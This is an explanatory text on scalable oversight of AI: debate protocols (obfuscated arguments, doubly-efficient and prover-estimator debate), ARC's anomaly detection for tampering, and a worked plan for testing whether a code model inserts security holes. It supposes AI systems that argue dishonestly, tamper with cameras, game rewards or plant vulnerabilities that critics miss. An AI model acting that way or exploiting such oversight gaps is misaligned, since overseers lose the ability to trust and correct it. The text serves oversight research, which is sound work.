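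Each round of debate narrows the dispute. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each round discards half of the remaining steps, ten rounds are enough to reach a single step. The 2018 paper proved that a polynomial-time judge can in principle use debate to decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation.

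### An error that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

A false claim that a number is prime shows how such an argument works. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a product of two primes, is itself prime. She divides the whole numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Both debaters know from the Rabin–Miller test that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so they know that an error exists. But to find it, Bob would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have factored.

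If Bob picks a range at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and he has to guess again when Alice splits that range into smaller ones. Even if the judge could check a range directly, Bob would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of finding the error at least once, which is more work than checking all 1,000 ranges.

Bob can't just say that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say this about any long argument, including a correct one. If the judge accepts the objection, no long argument can succeed, and if the judge ignores it, Alice wins with a false claim. The judge also can't rely on each step looking sound. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

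### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write her argument out in full, in steps that a person could judge. The simplest version of their protocol has three stages:

1. Alice writes out all T steps of the argument.
2. Bob reads them and names one that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the others.

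If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, Bob can find it by checking them in turn. An honest debater needs computation proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computation, and the proof doesn't depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP. The proof assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about each step.

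Human judgements also vary from person to person. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and rules for Alice if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these estimates could add up. If 1,000 estimates are each wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the probability of the final answer could be wrong by 100 points in the worst case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if no human judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements the judge has to ask for then depends on K but not on the length of the argument. For K = 1, though, the paper's formula still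 gives about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. The proof isn't tuned to keep this number small, so a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

A bigger limitation is that someone must be able to produce an argument that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. For the change to the program, Alice would have to document every line well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A prover with Ramanujan's intuition might have no such argument. For a neural network, Alice could easily write out every multiplication, but checking them would only confirm what the network outputs. To show that a predicted smiling face comes from a real person, she would need an explanation of the network, which the overseer didn't have enough compute to find.

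Bob, the second debater, may be unnecessary in some cases. In the older theory of interactive proofs, a single powerful prover can convince a much weaker verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two debaters because the main theorems of that theory fail when the computation depends on a black box such as human judgement. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult a black box.

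### Putting odds on the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short debates of the original proposal without requiring Bob to find the error. Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
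2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
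5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the claim directly, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a starting reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability, and the stakes rise in each round.

Suppose Alice defends a 1,000-step argument with one error that neither side can locate. Bob knows the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. Alice splits the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. Bob answers that exactly one block contains the error and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each block has a 90% chance of being sound. This is consistent with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing. She picks a block and splits it into ten, and Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being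 sound. After another split, he gives each single step a 99.9% chance.

The judge then checks the step that Alice has chosen. If she has said that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the step is right, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 when it's wrong. Her expected gain is therefore zero if she can't locate the error, and Bob doesn't have to locate it either.

#### Why the argument must be stable

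A dishonest Bob can use the same strategy when Alice is right. If all 1,000 steps are correct, he can claim that exactly one is wrong and give the same probabilities. Whichever step Alice chooses, the judge finds it correct and she gains only 0.001, before allowing for the higher stakes. The reward for honesty is so small that training might need on the order of 1,000 debates to detect it.

Alice does much better if her argument doesn't depend on every part being right. Suppose each claim rests on ten subclaims and fails only if at least five of them are wrong. If Bob says the main claim is certainly false, he has to expect at least five of the ten to be wrong, so he must give one of them a probability of 50% or less. Alice picks that one. By the same reasoning, he must give some subclaim 75% or less at the next level, and 87.5% or less at the third. The judge finds this third-level subclaim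 true, and Alice gains at least 0.125, which is 125 times as much as before.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the true answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the main answer with probability at most ρε. For ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, and for the ten pieces of evidence it is 2. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

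The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer all the subclaims correctly and the argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by how often she gives the right answer. This limit holds even if the argument isn't stable. A dishonest Alice therefore can't win by choosing a fragile argument, but an honest Alice may lose if all her arguments are fragile. Mathematical proofs may be fragile in this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check those parts of an argument separately.

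The theorem leaves three gaps for an overseer:

- **The computation Bob needs.** It grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.
- **How to find Bob.** The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. It therefore shows that a good Bob exists, without showing that training would produce him.
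- **Rare questions.** The guarantee covers average performance on a stated distribution of questions. Alice might answer 95% of them correctly and give a disastrous answer to one of the others.

An earlier version of the paper also had an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

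#### Experiments

Experiments with simpler forms of debate, using language models as debaters and judges, have shown some signs that debate makes judges more accurate on standard question sets. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This should help the honest side when the model's belief is true, but it doesn't solve the problem of errors nobody can find. The corrected paper on prover-estimator debate still lists training language models with the protocol as an open question.

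Debate also tests only whether an answer is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even when debaters are honest and follow the rules, the transcript can reveal information it shouldn't.

### Asking whether an output has its usual cause

An overseer who can't follow the reasons for an output might still be able to tell whether they are the usual ones. This is the aim of ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection. In the camera example, it would go roughly as follows:

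1. Collect plans for which the network predicts a smiling face and a person really was standing there.
2. Find an explanation of why the network predicts the face for those plans.
3. For a new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted face, and flag the plan if it doesn't.

If someone is going to tape a photograph over the lens, the network still predicts a face, but not through the part that normally represents a person. The method detects unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, so a strange plan passes if the network handles it in the normal way. The leaf-depth check for decision trees already works like this, because it flags any input that reaches a leaf few others reach.

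The overseer could then reserve intensive reviews for the flagged cases. But many useful actions work for new reasons. A new drug may cure a disease in a way that no earlier drug did, so the cure has no usual cause. The overseer would have to apply the test to the evidence instead, by asking whether the patient looks healthy on camera because they are healthy. Likewise, the accelerator's design could be completely new as long as its instruments gave their readings for the usual reason.

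Another difficulty is choosing what counts as usual. The training cases may include a little undetected tampering, so the overseer might flag any output that relies on a mechanism responsible for fewer than 1% of those cases. But if untampered pictures arise in 1,000 ways, each responsible for 0.1% of cases, the detector will flag every untampered picture. With a much lower threshold, it might miss the tampering.

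These difficulties are hard to resolve because nobody has defined "the usual reason" precisely. The ARC researcher who admitted in 2026 that the idea still wasn't a well-defined conjecture also wrote that nobody had found serious evidence for it. He couldn't begin to say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, but thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. For now, an overseer can't estimate how much computation it would take.

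### A worked decision

Suppose a company wants to use a trillion-weight model to write changes to its software, and the overseer worries that the model will introduce security holes. The overseer has two reviewers for six weeks (480 hours in total) and a computation budget equal to 1% of what was used to train the model.

The overseer first has to choose a target. Each test below assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes to judge one disputed point in each change.

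| Target | Estimated price | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A readable account of the whole model | No known method at this size | Reject |
| A proof that no request leads to a hole | Beyond current verifiers | Reject |
| The cause of each hole | About 12 hours per success, even for a short prompt | Use only for a few serious cases |
| Evidence that the rate is below one in a million | 3 million changes, 250,000 hours | Reject |
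| Evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 | 3,000 changes, 250 hours | Choose |

The figure of 3,000 changes comes from the 3/N rule for tests without a failure. If each change takes 20,000 tokens and a second model uses ten times as much computation to criticise it, 3,000 changes take about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. That is 0.001% of the training computation, so computation isn't the obstacle.

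The overseer uses the simpler form of debate, because doubly-efficient debate would require the model to justify every line, and nobody has shown how to train language models in prover-estimator debate. The critic names the most suspicious part of each change, the two models argue until they reach a narrow point of disagreement, and a reviewer settles it.

This method misses any hole that the critic can't find. To measure how often that happens, engineers spend 200 hours planting 100 holes in other changes. Suppose the critic exposes 90 of them. If the reviewers find no holes in the 3,000 test changes, the limit on the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000, to account for the tenth the critic misses. If they confirm one hole, the limit is about 1.8 in 1,000.

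The overseer can still avoid using the model where a flaw would do the most damage. If 2% of a company's code changes affect logins or payments, people could write those, and the company would keep most of the benefit of using the model.

If the reviewers find no holes, the overseer can claim with roughly 95% confidence that, on requests like those tested, the model introduces holes like the planted ones in at most about 1.1 of every 1,000 changes. The test would not show why the model behaves this way, how it will behave on other requests, or whether it is introducing holes that the critic can't find.
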